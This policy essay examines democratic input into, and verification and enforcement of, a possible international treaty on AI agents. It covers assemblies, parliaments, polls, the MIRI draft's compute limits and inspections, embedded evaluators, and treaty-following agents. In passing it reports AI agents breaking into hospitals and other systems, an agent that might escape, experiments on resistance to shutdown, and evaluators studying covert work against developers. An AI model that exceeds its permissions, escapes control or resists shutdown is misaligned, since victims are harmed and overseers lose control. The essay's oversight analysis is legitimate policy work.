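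Assemblies are also too slow to stop an agent that is breaking into hospitals. The fourteen sessions on food took eight weeks, after months of recruitment and preparation, and a treaty body would need more time to reply. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly can set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly, and can judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately. For example, members might decide that regulators may suspend an agent for ten days without a hearing but must then publish their reasons.

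This deals with emergencies better than with ordinary progress in AI. New models appear every few weeks, so if members spent a year discussing one generation of agents, their conclusions could be out of date by the time they reported. They would do better to discuss agents' powers, such as moving money without approval, than particular products. A smaller group of former members could meet each quarter to decide whether a new development justified another full assembly.

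*AI and democratic publics* raises an objection that better procedure cannot answer. It argues that supporters of sortition imagine individuals who set their interests aside and reason together, while real democracy depends on lasting groups that compete, bargain and come back after a defeat. One of its examples is the American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, donors' families, doctors and scientists argued about it for ten years before reaching a compromise that most of them could accept. They had the time and motivation because the outcome affected their own lives.

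An assembly that disbands after eight weeks lacks that staying power. Its members cannot organise a strike, fund a lawsuit or campaign against a minister who breaks a promise. But organised groups also leave people out, including future customers of agents that do not exist yet. The two could support each other if, for example, a randomly chosen assembly recommended a limit on payments, and trade unions, consumer groups and savings cooperatives used the recommendation to press governments for years.

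### The case for AI localism

Some researchers would start locally. Stefaan Verhulst and Mona Sloane popularised the term "AI localism" in 2020 for rules that cities and communities make when national governments have not acted. San Francisco had barred its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019. Supporters argue that local people know how a technology will affect their streets and schools, and that a city council can carry out their recommendations.

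The best precedent for citizens' assemblies predates the term. In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, argued over whether Harvard should build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists combine genetic material from different species. The city set up a review board of nonspecialists, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research under safeguards similar to those scientists had proposed, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026).

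The article credits these clear rules with attracting the biotechnology companies that now fill the area. The rules may well have helped, but so did the presence of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A safer conclusion is that lay people could examine a frightening technology without either banning it or giving the scientists everything they wanted. Because the city appointed the board's members, this is evidence for lay judgment but not for choosing members by lottery.

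Cambridge officials could also inspect or close the laboratory because it was within the city limits. A city dealing with agents would lack this advantage, since an agent that empties a resident's account may run on a server abroad, under the control of somebody the city cannot identify. A national government can also override the city's rules, and a developer with customers in a thousand towns could face different conditions in each.

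Supporters can reply that many important decisions about agents are local. A city can decide whether agents handle its housing applications or control its traffic lights, and it can write conditions into its contracts with suppliers. Companies that dislike having different rules in each city may start to support a national or international standard. For these local decisions, an agent treaty could set minimum protections and let cities add to them.

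Local assemblies would also give small states the representation that a global lottery cannot. A country of 5 million could draw 100 members of its own, who could discuss agents in their own language and send their conclusions to the global assembly. Members of the global assembly can also take the discussion home, as Anna Mbabazi, a Ugandan farmer, did in her village after taking part in the 2026 assembly. If a hundred villages and cities discussed the same question about agents, negotiators would learn far more about where people disagree than 105 members could tell them. However, the places that volunteered would not be a random sample of the world.

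## Using parliaments, popular votes and opinion polls

Only states can join a treaty on AI agents, no matter how many villages and cities discuss the subject. In most democracies the government needs its parliament's approval to join, which gives people a say through the representatives they elect. A few countries also let voters decide directly.

### When a parliament can step in

A parliament has the most influence before talks begin, if it can set the negotiating mandate, meaning the instructions on what the government's negotiators should seek and may accept. Danish ministers must present their position on important EU business to a parliamentary committee before they negotiate in Brussels, and they cannot go ahead if a majority objects. With the same power over a treaty on AI agents, a committee could tell the government to insist on a ban on voting by agents, or to refuse an exemption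 for testing.

Parliaments more often get involved after the text is finished. EU governments gave the European Commission its mandate to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the European Parliament voted on the treaty about two years after negotiations ended. European Interest reports that 74 members abstained. Parliament could approve or reject the convention, but it could not restore the duties on companies that negotiators had dropped.

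Some countries can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament. In Britain, the government lays a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days and can then ratify it unless MPs arrange a vote and object.

Legislators have more freedom when they write the national law that implements a treaty. If a treaty required spending limits for agents without setting an amount, a parliament could choose €500 or €5,000, and the owner of the plumbing firm could write to her representative about it. Most treaties also let a parliament go further than the treaty requires.

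Parliaments can pressure companies and governments without a treaty. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that a House of Commons committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to a hearing on 13 October 2026 to ask about compulsory independent testing and reporting of serious incidents. More than 100 British parliamentarians had earlier demanded binding rules for the most advanced systems, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. The British government had still not signed the Call for Control when it launched in September.

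### Thirty-four senators or 50,000 signatures

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block it when all 100 vote. Every state has two senators, so the seventeen least populous states, home to about 7% of Americans, have enough votes to block a treaty. They rarely vote as a group, but treaties that most senators support can still fail. In December 2012, the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of two-thirds.

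US presidents can avoid a Senate vote by making an executive agreement instead of a treaty, as Barack Obama did with the Paris climate agreement. This would be quicker for an agreement on AI agents, but Congress would probably still have to pass a law before regulators could impose new duties on developers. The United States has no national referendums, so voters could not decide directly on either kind of agreement.

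Swiss voters decide directly on some treaties. Joining a supranational body or a collective security organisation requires a majority of voters nationwide and a majority of the cantons, the regions that make up the country. In 2002, 54.6% of voters chose to join the UN, but the cantons backed it by only 12 to 11. For many other important treaties, including those that require new federal laws, opponents can force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, and a simple majority of voters decides. They could probably do this for an AI agent treaty that placed new duties on companies.

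A Swiss referendum gives the public the strongest say described so far, but it comes as late as the Senate's vote, after the government has signed. Senators can attach reservations, which exclude or modify part of a treaty for their own country if the treaty allows it. Voters can only answer yes or no, so someone who likes everything in a treaty on AI agents except its exemption for armies must accept the exemption or reject the whole treaty.

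Even a clear "no" vote may change little. In April 2016, 61% of voters in a Dutch advisory referendum rejected an EU agreement with Ukraine, on a turnout of 32%. The ballots did not show whether they objected to EU expansion, Ukraine's government or their own government. EU leaders stated that the agreement did not promise Ukraine membership, and the Netherlands ratified the unchanged text in 2017.

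A parliament can use a refusal to win changes, because it can explain its objections and vote again. In February 2010, the European Parliament rejected a deal that gave American investigators data on international bank transfers. The negotiators added a requirement that Europol, the EU's police agency, check each American request, and Parliament approved the new version that July. But only two sides had to agree to the change. If one parliament rejected a treaty on AI agents that forty states had negotiated, the other thirty-nine might well refuse to reopen it.

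The threat of a "no" vote is most useful while governments are still negotiating the text of an agreement. A government that expects a referendum has a reason to show drafts to likely opponents, and it can tell other delegations that its voters will not accept a particular clause.

### Legislators across borders

Parliamentarians for Global Action wants legislators to take part before an agreement is drafted. By 23 November 2026, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed its declaration, according to Biometric Update. They support Singapore's proposal for a UN framework convention and want the General Assembly to pass a resolution that starts negotiations. They say parliamentarians "must have a structured role in shaping and scrutinizing" any UN framework. The resolution could give them that role by requiring every delegation to include members of government and opposition parties, with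 access to the drafts.

The 58 signatories speak for themselves, not for their parliaments, and none has promised to vote for a treaty. They are a modest start, since the world has more than 40,000 national legislators. A year earlier, more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries met in Malaysia and produced the *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025) of the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), which links national parliaments. They expressed deep concern about the lack of adequate safeguards on AI, according to IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025).

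Appeals by legislators have not yet brought many ratifications. In June 2026 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members sit in national parliaments, urged states to ratify the AI convention (Council of Europe, *Parliamentary Assembly warns of risks of AI*, 2026). Four months later, no state had ratified it.

Democracy Without Borders, an international civil society organisation, proposes a permanent UN Parliamentary Assembly. Its *Global survey* calls this a step towards a democratic world parliament. The usual plan is to begin with an advisory body of national legislators and hold direct elections later. The European Parliament developed in a similar way. National parliaments chose its members when it started in 1952, and voters first elected them in 1979.

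Supporters could use Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets the General Assembly create subsidiary bodies to help with its work. Democracy International quotes Andreas Bummel, the director of Democracy Without Borders, calling it a "well-established and flexible legal mechanism". He was talking about global citizens' assemblies, but Article 22 does not limit who may sit in a subsidiary body. Using it would also avoid a Charter amendment, which all five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify.

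The new assembly would have little power under Article 22, because the General Assembly cannot pass on powers it does not have. The legislators could question officials, propose clauses for an agent treaty and publish their objections, but they could not make law or stop the treaty. Governments would also have to agree on how to share out the seats. The UNPA Campaign's *Civil society declaration on SDG16 backs a UN parliamentary body* mentions one draft formula from the Global Governance Forum. Under any formula, some members would still come from parliaments without competitive elections.

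### Would people want a world parliament?

Democracy Without Borders' *Global public opinion on a world parliament* (2026) reports the results of a survey the organisation commissioned in 2025, which asked people in 101 countries whether they would support or oppose "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". Forty per cent of respondents were in favour, 27% were against and 33% were neutral. Supporters outnumbered opponents in 85 countries. The other 16 are all democracies, most of them rich, and in 11 of those the neutral group was the largest.

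The organisation has campaigned for this idea for years, but it cautions that few people know the proposal, that opinions could shift a lot if more did, and that the results are only indications. The headline figure is also easy to slant because 33% of respondents took no side. Support is 40% of all respondents, or 60% of those who took a side.

In *Who wants a world Parliament?*, Farrar (2026) puts the sample at 117,000 and suspects that people might have answered differently about a parliament that could overrule national governments. That is a fair criticism, since the question did not specify the parliament's powers. However, people do not always reject a more powerful body. When researchers from Oxford and Dublin asked about a democratic world government focused on global issues, majorities supported it in every country surveyed except the United States, with support at 64% in Britain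 and 45% in the United States (EJIL: Talk!, *Public majorities worldwide support a democratic world government focused on global issues*). The two surveys differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the wording, but "democratic" and "focused on global issues" probably reassured some people.

Neither result shows what people think about AI agents. Somebody could want an elected world parliament and hope that it would leave agents alone.

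### Public consent as a condition for lifting a ban

Public opinion could also help decide when a ban ends. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The statement does not define "strong" or "public", or give a method for measuring buy-in. A treaty that made the end of a ban on self-copying agents depend on public consent would need to specify whose consent counts, how much is enough and how to measure it.

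Treaty drafters have little earlier work on public consent to use. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares seven kinds of condition for relaxing limits on AI, and public consent is not one of them. Two of Finke's criteria are still useful here. A good condition should track the real risk, and everyone should be able to tell when the parties have met it. A referendum does well on the second criterion but badly on the first, because it shows whether people accept a risk but not how big the risk is. Consent should therefore be added to safety evidence and never replace it.

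Finke also expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition, whatever its purpose. If the condition were public support, they could advertise until they had it.

Opinion polls, referendums and parliamentary votes have different weaknesses. Polls are cheap, and researchers can repeat them every few months in many countries, but respondents know that their answers decide nothing. In a referendum the answer counts, and the campaign gives people time to hear both sides. But turnout can be low, many states never hold referendums, and some voters will use the vote to punish an unpopular government. Legislators can read the safety file, and they can lose their seats if they decide badly. But voters chose most of them for their views on issues such as taxes or hospitals, and party leaders may tell them how to vote.

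A parliamentary vote is probably the best formal requirement, since almost every state has a legislature. The treaty could also require a poll with agreed wording, with the results published before the vote, so that legislators who ignored public opinion would have to do so openly. Neither would help much where voters cannot replace the legislators.

### Three states and one question

Suppose three states have banned AI agents from copying themselves without approval and now ask their people whether to lift the ban. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everyone has an opinion.

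| State | Population | Share saying yes | People saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 million | 70% | 980 million |
| B | 340 million | 45% | 153 million |
| C | 10 million | 40% | 4 million |
| Total | 1,750 million | 65% | 1,137 million |

Across the three states, 65% of people say yes, but only one state has a majority in favour. The ban therefore ends if the treaty goes by the share of people in favour, but stays if it goes by the number of states. The three states' percentages average 52%, so a treaty that gave each state's result equal weight would narrowly lift the ban.

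If a majority of all people decides, State A controls the result. Its 980 million supporters of ending the ban are 56% of the total, so the ban would end even if everyone in B and C voted no. But if every state had to agree, the 6 million people who said no in State C could keep the ban in place for all 1,750 million.

The EU's governments face the same conflict when they vote on laws. A law normally needs the support of 55% of member states, which must together contain at least 65% of the EU's population. Under this rule the ban would stay, because State A easily passes the population test but is only a third of the states. Requiring both majorities suits a decision that nobody can reverse, such as letting agents spread freely. A simple majority of states might be enough to lift a ban on agents owning property, since governments could bring it back.

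### What people say about AI rules

Finke notes that polling on limits to AI is sparse in most countries. Four surveys from 2025 are among the more informative. The polling company YouGov ran one for the British campaign group ControlAI, and Gallup ran another with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. The Future of Life Institute and the Pew Research Center published the other two.

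| Survey | Sample and dates | Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults, January 2025 | Should developers have to prove AI safe before release? | 87% yes |
| | | Should the law ban AI that can escape its environment? | 75% yes |
| | | Should the law ban smarter-than-human AI? | 60% yes |
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Should government keep AI safety rules even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes |
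| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Should superhuman AI wait until it is proven safe, or never be built? | 64% chose one of these |
| Pew | Adults in 25 countries, early 2025 | Do you trust the EU, the US or China to regulate AI effectively? | Medians of 53%, 37% and 27% |

British support varied with the rule proposed. In the same poll, support for requiring proof of safety was 27 points higher than support for banning smarter-than-human AI. A campaigner and a company could each quote the poll truthfully and give opposite impressions. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also campaign for strict limits, so their choice of questions deserves some suspicion.

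Pew's figures matter for how a treaty is reached, because a deal between Washington and Beijing would start with a legitimacy problem in other countries if people there trust neither government to regulate AI. There is also some evidence of growing support for international institutions with enforcement powers. The UNPA Campaign's page cites the Global Solidarity Report 2026, which found this across 31 countries.

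None of the questions in the table concerns an agent that pays bills, directs a company or decides a benefit claim. All four surveys also predate the break-ins of summer 2026. A poll for treaty negotiators would need to ask about particular powers, with questions such as "Should an AI agent be able to move more than €1,000 from your account without asking you first?"

### What a poll cannot measure

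People answer poll questions about things they know nothing about. In a Cincinnati study published in 1980, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had invented. Many people asked about self-copying agents would be in a similar position. Pollsters can offer a "don't know" option or explain the subject first, but a fair explanation takes more than two sentences. The main advantage of deliberative polls and assemblies chosen by lot is that they allow time for one.

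Support can also shrink when people see what they would have to give up. In 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a law to help the country meet its Paris Agreement targets, partly through charges on fuel and flights. Early polls had shown about 60% in favour. Two years later, 59% accepted a climate law that relied on subsidies instead of new taxes. Gallup's question does mention a drawback, slower development, but few people can picture what that would mean for them. Pollsters could test support harder by asking whether people would accept higher bank charges, or a longer wait for a new medicine, in return for stricter limits on agents.

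In states without free speech, people may hide what they think. Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many do. They give each person a list of statements and ask how many the person agrees with, but not which ones. Half the people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with that statement, without anyone having to say whether they do. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick used this method in China and published the results in *The China Quarterly* in 2024. More than 90% of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but the list experiments gave estimates between 50% and 70%.

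People would probably answer more frankly about AI agents than about the ruling party, unless the government had already announced its own view. But an error of that size in one large country could decide the outcome for everyone. If real support in State A were 50% rather than 70%, the share of all people in favour would fall from 65% to 49%, and the ban would stay in place.

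## Checking compliance and responding to breaches

If voters in those three states kept the ban on self-copying agents, each government would still want to know whether the other two were obeying it. Checking this is called verification. It is easier for some duties than others, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot see an agent's permissions, which are software settings.

### What an inspector could see

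The table ranks seven duties from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Duty | Evidence | Who would have to grant access |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a law or publish a notice | The law or the public register | Nobody |
| Keep training runs below a limit | Chip sales, power use and buildings, then records inside the data centre | Nobody for the outside view; the owner and its government for the rest |
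| Test a model before release | A repeat of the test on the same model | The developer |
| Give agents an identity | The credentials that agents present | Banks and websites that deal with agents |
| Report incidents | The victim's logs, compared with the developer's | The victim and the developer |
| Limit an agent's permissions | Account settings, payment records, interviews with staff | The operator and its bank |
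| Keep agents out of military decisions | Written orders, observed exercises | The armed forces |

The first row covers many of the public's rights under the treaty. Anyone can discover that a regulator never published the file on a new agent, and can report this through the complaints procedures described earlier. But the existence of a law does not show that companies follow it.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100s, a common type, draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. Power companies, chip sellers and neighbours would notice a site of that size.

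Permissions are among the hardest things to check because changing one leaves almost no trace outside the firm. If the owner of the plumbing firm raised her agent's payment limit from €500 to €50,000, only she and her bank would know. International inspectors could not visit millions of small firms. National regulators could audit a sample of operators instead, and the treaty body could check the regulators. The UN's civil aviation agency similarly audits how governments supervise their airlines.

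The ranking is a problem for anyone who wants to protect ordinary people. Large training runs are relatively easy to check, but when an agent empties someone's account, the harm comes from what the agent was permitted to do, which is harder to check.

### A draft written to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most detailed treaty text on AI, with fifteen articles and commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The draft is designed to prevent superintelligence rather than to govern everyday agents, so a firm could obey every article and still give an existing model its bank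 password. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

The draft's central rule would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The technical body that the treaty creates would see all the training code and data beforehand. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but argue that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

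The parties would then have to know where the chips are. Each would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in facilities declared to the technical body. Each party would also have to update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

The cluster size follows from the training limit. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful calculations a second, so reaching 10²² takes them:

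10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

Reaching 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, about two years. The owner of a cluster below the limit could therefore train a small model freely, but a prohibited run would be impractical.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 H100 chips or more. National authorities would look for smaller ones through sales records and compulsory reporting. New chips are easier to track because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and their production depends on a machine made only by the Dutch company ASML.

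Inspectors inside a declared data centre could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the owner's declared jobs to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Secure devices on the chips might eventually replace many visits, but the draft cites an estimate that these would take two to five years to develop.

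All this would reveal much more about training than about agents. According to the draft's own commentary, checking whether somebody is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. From outside, a chip running an agent that steals from a bank may look much like one running an agent that books flights.

The draft's protections for whistleblowers would suit an agent treaty better. The draft would protect employees, contractors and officials who report violations, cancel any contract term that forbids them to speak, and offer them and their families asylum. An employee may be the only person willing to tell an inspector that a company has given its agents powers the treaty bars. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protection.

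A party could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The host government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and the host and requesting governments would both approve the team. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

However, each inspection would need the consent of the treaty's executive council, whose first members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting them use their own intelligence services. Other countries, such as Kenya or Australia, would have to rely on those two governments. The public would have no right to information, although the head of the technical body could publish details to reduce the risk of human extinction.

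### Evaluators with a company laptop

The MIRI draft would also place American and Chinese auditors inside some high-risk organisations. Two companies have begun a voluntary version without government involvement. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access an employee has, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI within hours.

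Such access could reveal much more than a test of a finished model. An evaluator who found that an agent had broken into a system could read its training records, look for similar cases and ask engineers why they had missed those cases. Evaluators with this access are the people most likely to learn of an incident like the Medicare breach before the victim does.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR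 may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

These terms improve on an earlier contract, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's August report for METR without seeing the evidence behind it (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review, though it did neither.

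Redactions can still hide the most important evidence. In November, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own work on AI research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*), METR added that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". Readers therefore could not fully check METR's reasoning.

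OpenAI's programme began on 16 November with four groups. METR is examining the alignment and monitoring of the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, while Transluce and Goodfire have narrower technical tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

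Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say this falls well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

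Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but agrees that OpenAI has not met the pledge. Both judgments seem fair. The evaluators may uncover problems, but employee-like access should include ordinary conversations with colleagues.

### Whether a rival would believe them

A Chinese official would have good reason to doubt a favourable report on an American developer. The companies choose their evaluators, decide what to redact and can end the voluntary arrangement. Some evaluators also have other business with the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with the consulting firm. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial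 ties to the company they assess.

Changing who pays the evaluators would not remove doubts about them. An evaluator could be independent of OpenAI but still be subject to American law, so a Chinese official might suspect that the US government could silence it. Landemore and Tang object that the evaluators also use the companies' own definitions of risk, so a treaty would need common thresholds before anyone could say whether a party had complied.

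States sometimes accept each other's evaluations, within limits. Because they have worked together for decades, aviation regulators commonly rely on certificates from the country where a manufacturer is based. But after the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft before the American regulator did, and European officials carried out their own review before letting it fly again.

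Close allies could probably recognise each other's tests of AI agents, like the club of countries described earlier. The United States and China would be more likely to insist on joint teams, as in the MIRI draft. The two countries could begin with tests that a second team can repeat. If American evaluators reported that a model had refused to copy itself in 500 trials, Chinese evaluators could run the same trials in a secure room without taking a copy of the model. Both teams could record the model's digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its weights, and use it later to check that the company was running the version they had tested.

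American nuclear regulation offers a model for making this access compulsory. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors, whom the plant's owner does not choose, at each commercial power plant. An agent treaty could create a pool of evaluators from several countries and let the treaty body assign them. The treaty should also let an independent panel decide whether a redaction protects a real secret, because rival states and the public cannot judge a passage they are not allowed to read.

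### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Some of this inspection might become unnecessary if agents refused to break the rules. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. It focuses on agents that states deploy, such as those in armies, intelligence services and ministries, and leaves private agents, like the plumbing firm's, for later work.

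Governments would agree on the text that the agents must follow. Developers would then train and configure the agents to check each goal and planned action against that text. Suppose the treaty banned agents from entering a computer system without its owner's consent, and an official ordered an agent to collect documents from a foreign ministry's server. The agent could search the ministry's public website but would refuse to use a stolen password, even if the official insisted.

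The idea is attractive because governments dislike opening secret operations to inspectors. If they could prove that all their agents had this constraint, they would not need to reveal every order the agents received. It has modest precedents, since developers already train models to follow written principles and Scale AI has marketed a military model trained partly on the laws of war.

Somebody would still have to interpret the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters read a text in good faith and give its words their ordinary meaning in light of their context and the treaty's purpose. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents apply these rules directly. Governments could also write special rules for the agents and appoint a court or arbitrators to settle disputes.

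The ban on unauthorised entry shows why both may be necessary. If a contractor runs a ministry's server, the contractor's consent might be enough, or the ministry might have to agree too. Agents from different developers could reach different answers, each influenced by how its developer trained it. A joint tribunal could issue one interpretation, which developers would have to update every agent to follow. The tribunal should publish its rulings, because otherwise an important part of how the treaty is interpreted would be contained in models that citizens cannot examine.

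A more basic objection is that the scheme depends on the kind of inspection it is supposed to reduce. A government can promise that all its agents follow the treaty, but other parties would need to confirm that the agents in use are the ones it showed them. This is still easier than reading every order, because an inspector could check a model's fingerprint without learning its mission. But this check would not show whether the government had declared all its agents.

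The agents may also lack the facts. For example, an agent cannot tell from the treaty whether the person who approved a security test owned the computer. Training does not guarantee obedience either, as the experiments on resistance to shutdown described earlier suggest. *Treaty-Following AI* makes its claims conditional on solving the outstanding technical, legal and political problems. For now, an agent's refusal could supplement outside controls but not replace them.

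### When a state answers for an agent

If a ministry's AI agent broke the treaty, the state might deny responsibility because no official had ordered the act. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes an updated reading of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which the actions of a state's treaty-following agents would count as the state's own conduct. It argues that giving the agents legal personality would be unnecessary and perhaps counterproductive. A treaty could settle the question in one sentence by making each party responsible for every agent its public bodies deploy.

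Agents belonging to private companies are a harder case because a state is not automatically responsible for what companies do, but the duty of care described earlier may apply. Just Security explains that this duty covers malfunctions as well as deliberate misuse, and harm to foreign companies and individuals as well as to states. Even if an agent escaped, a government could argue that it had taken care by requiring secure testing, checking that developers complied and acting on warnings.

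National lawsuits are one way to show such care. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. The suit may deter other companies, but Bonta brought it under American law, and a foreign government cannot count on a state prosecutor to bring such a suit.

A state that has broken international law must stop the violation and repair the harm. The best-known example of cross-border damage by a private company is the Trail smelter, a Canadian metal works whose fumes harmed farms in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration and paid compensation, and in 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. The case would be of limited help to Australia, because the tribunal required clear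 evidence of serious harm and the only harm from the Medicare breach may have been the cost of an investigation.

Space law has a better rule for that kind of loss. A state that launches a satellite is liable for damage on the ground even if it took every precaution, and even if a private company owns the satellite. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Nobody was hurt, but Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981.

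An agent treaty could adopt a limited version of this rule. The operator or developer and its insurer would pay first, and the developer's home state would cover the rest up to a fixed amount, including the cost of investigating a break-in. Governments might resist guaranteeing private companies' debts, but the obligation would give them a financial reason to supervise testing. It would also mean that a hospital in a poor country would not have to sue a developer in California.

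### Suspension, sanctions and force

Compensation comes after the harm, so the treaty also needs a way to stop an ongoing breach. Under the MIRI draft, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Although this is fast for diplomacy, it is too slow when an agent is emptying bank accounts. Banks and regulators should be able to block the agent immediately, under a short emergency suspension like the ten-day one suggested earlier.

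If a government failed to correct the problem, the other parties could suspend access for the companies it was supposed to supervise. They might refuse permits for new agents first and block existing ones only if that didn't work. Customers would then have time to avoid a sudden shutdown like Anthropic's in June.

International law already allows a state injured by a breach to take countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations to the state responsible. These countermeasures must be proportionate, aim to restore compliance and not involve force. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that every UN member must carry out, but Just Security notes that political divisions often prevent it from acting. The United States and China can each veto sanctions, so the Council could not realistically punish either of them.

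The MIRI draft goes much further by allowing a party to sabotage or seize computer hardware, or destroy it by military action, when there is credible evidence that somebody is building or about to build superintelligence. Force would be a last resort, and the attacking state would have to publish its reasons, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

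The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers have long disputed whether a state may strike before one occurs. A country outside the treaty would not have promised not to retaliate. The executive council would review each strike afterwards, but the United States or China could again block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues accept these dangers because they consider superintelligence at least as dangerous as a nuclear war. That reasoning does not apply to agents that misuse a payment card, and a treaty on everyday agents should leave out military force.

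### What the record of treaties suggests

Milder penalties may still be essential. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 with stronger methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve these other treaties.

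That is discouraging for anyone who hopes that principles, reports and meetings will control AI agents. It also fits the weakness of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which leaves so much to each party. But the evidence on enforcement is weaker than evidence from a controlled experiment, because governments choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept. They may accept strong penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. If so, adding the same penalties to a treaty on AI agents would achieve less than the comparison suggests.

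Many of the underlying studies also cannot easily establish what would have happened without the treaty. They often compare states that joined with states that did not. If a ban on landmines also made states outside it reluctant to use them, that comparison would miss part of the ban's effect. An average across such different subjects can also hide individual successes, and the results come from a tiny fraction of the world's treaties. Hoffman and colleagues found that successful treaties seemed to work more through social pressure and changing norms than through long legal processes.

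Trade agreements are a useful guide because their penalties are ordinary and usually proportionate. A country that loses a dispute at the World Trade Organization and does not comply can face higher tariffs, up to a fixed value. An agent treaty could likewise attach modest, automatic penalties to breaches that are easy to prove, such as an undeclared data centre or a late incident report. Wrongly granted permissions will mostly come to light after somebody has lost money, so victims who can prove their losses and have a right to compensation may enforce those rules better than inspectors could.

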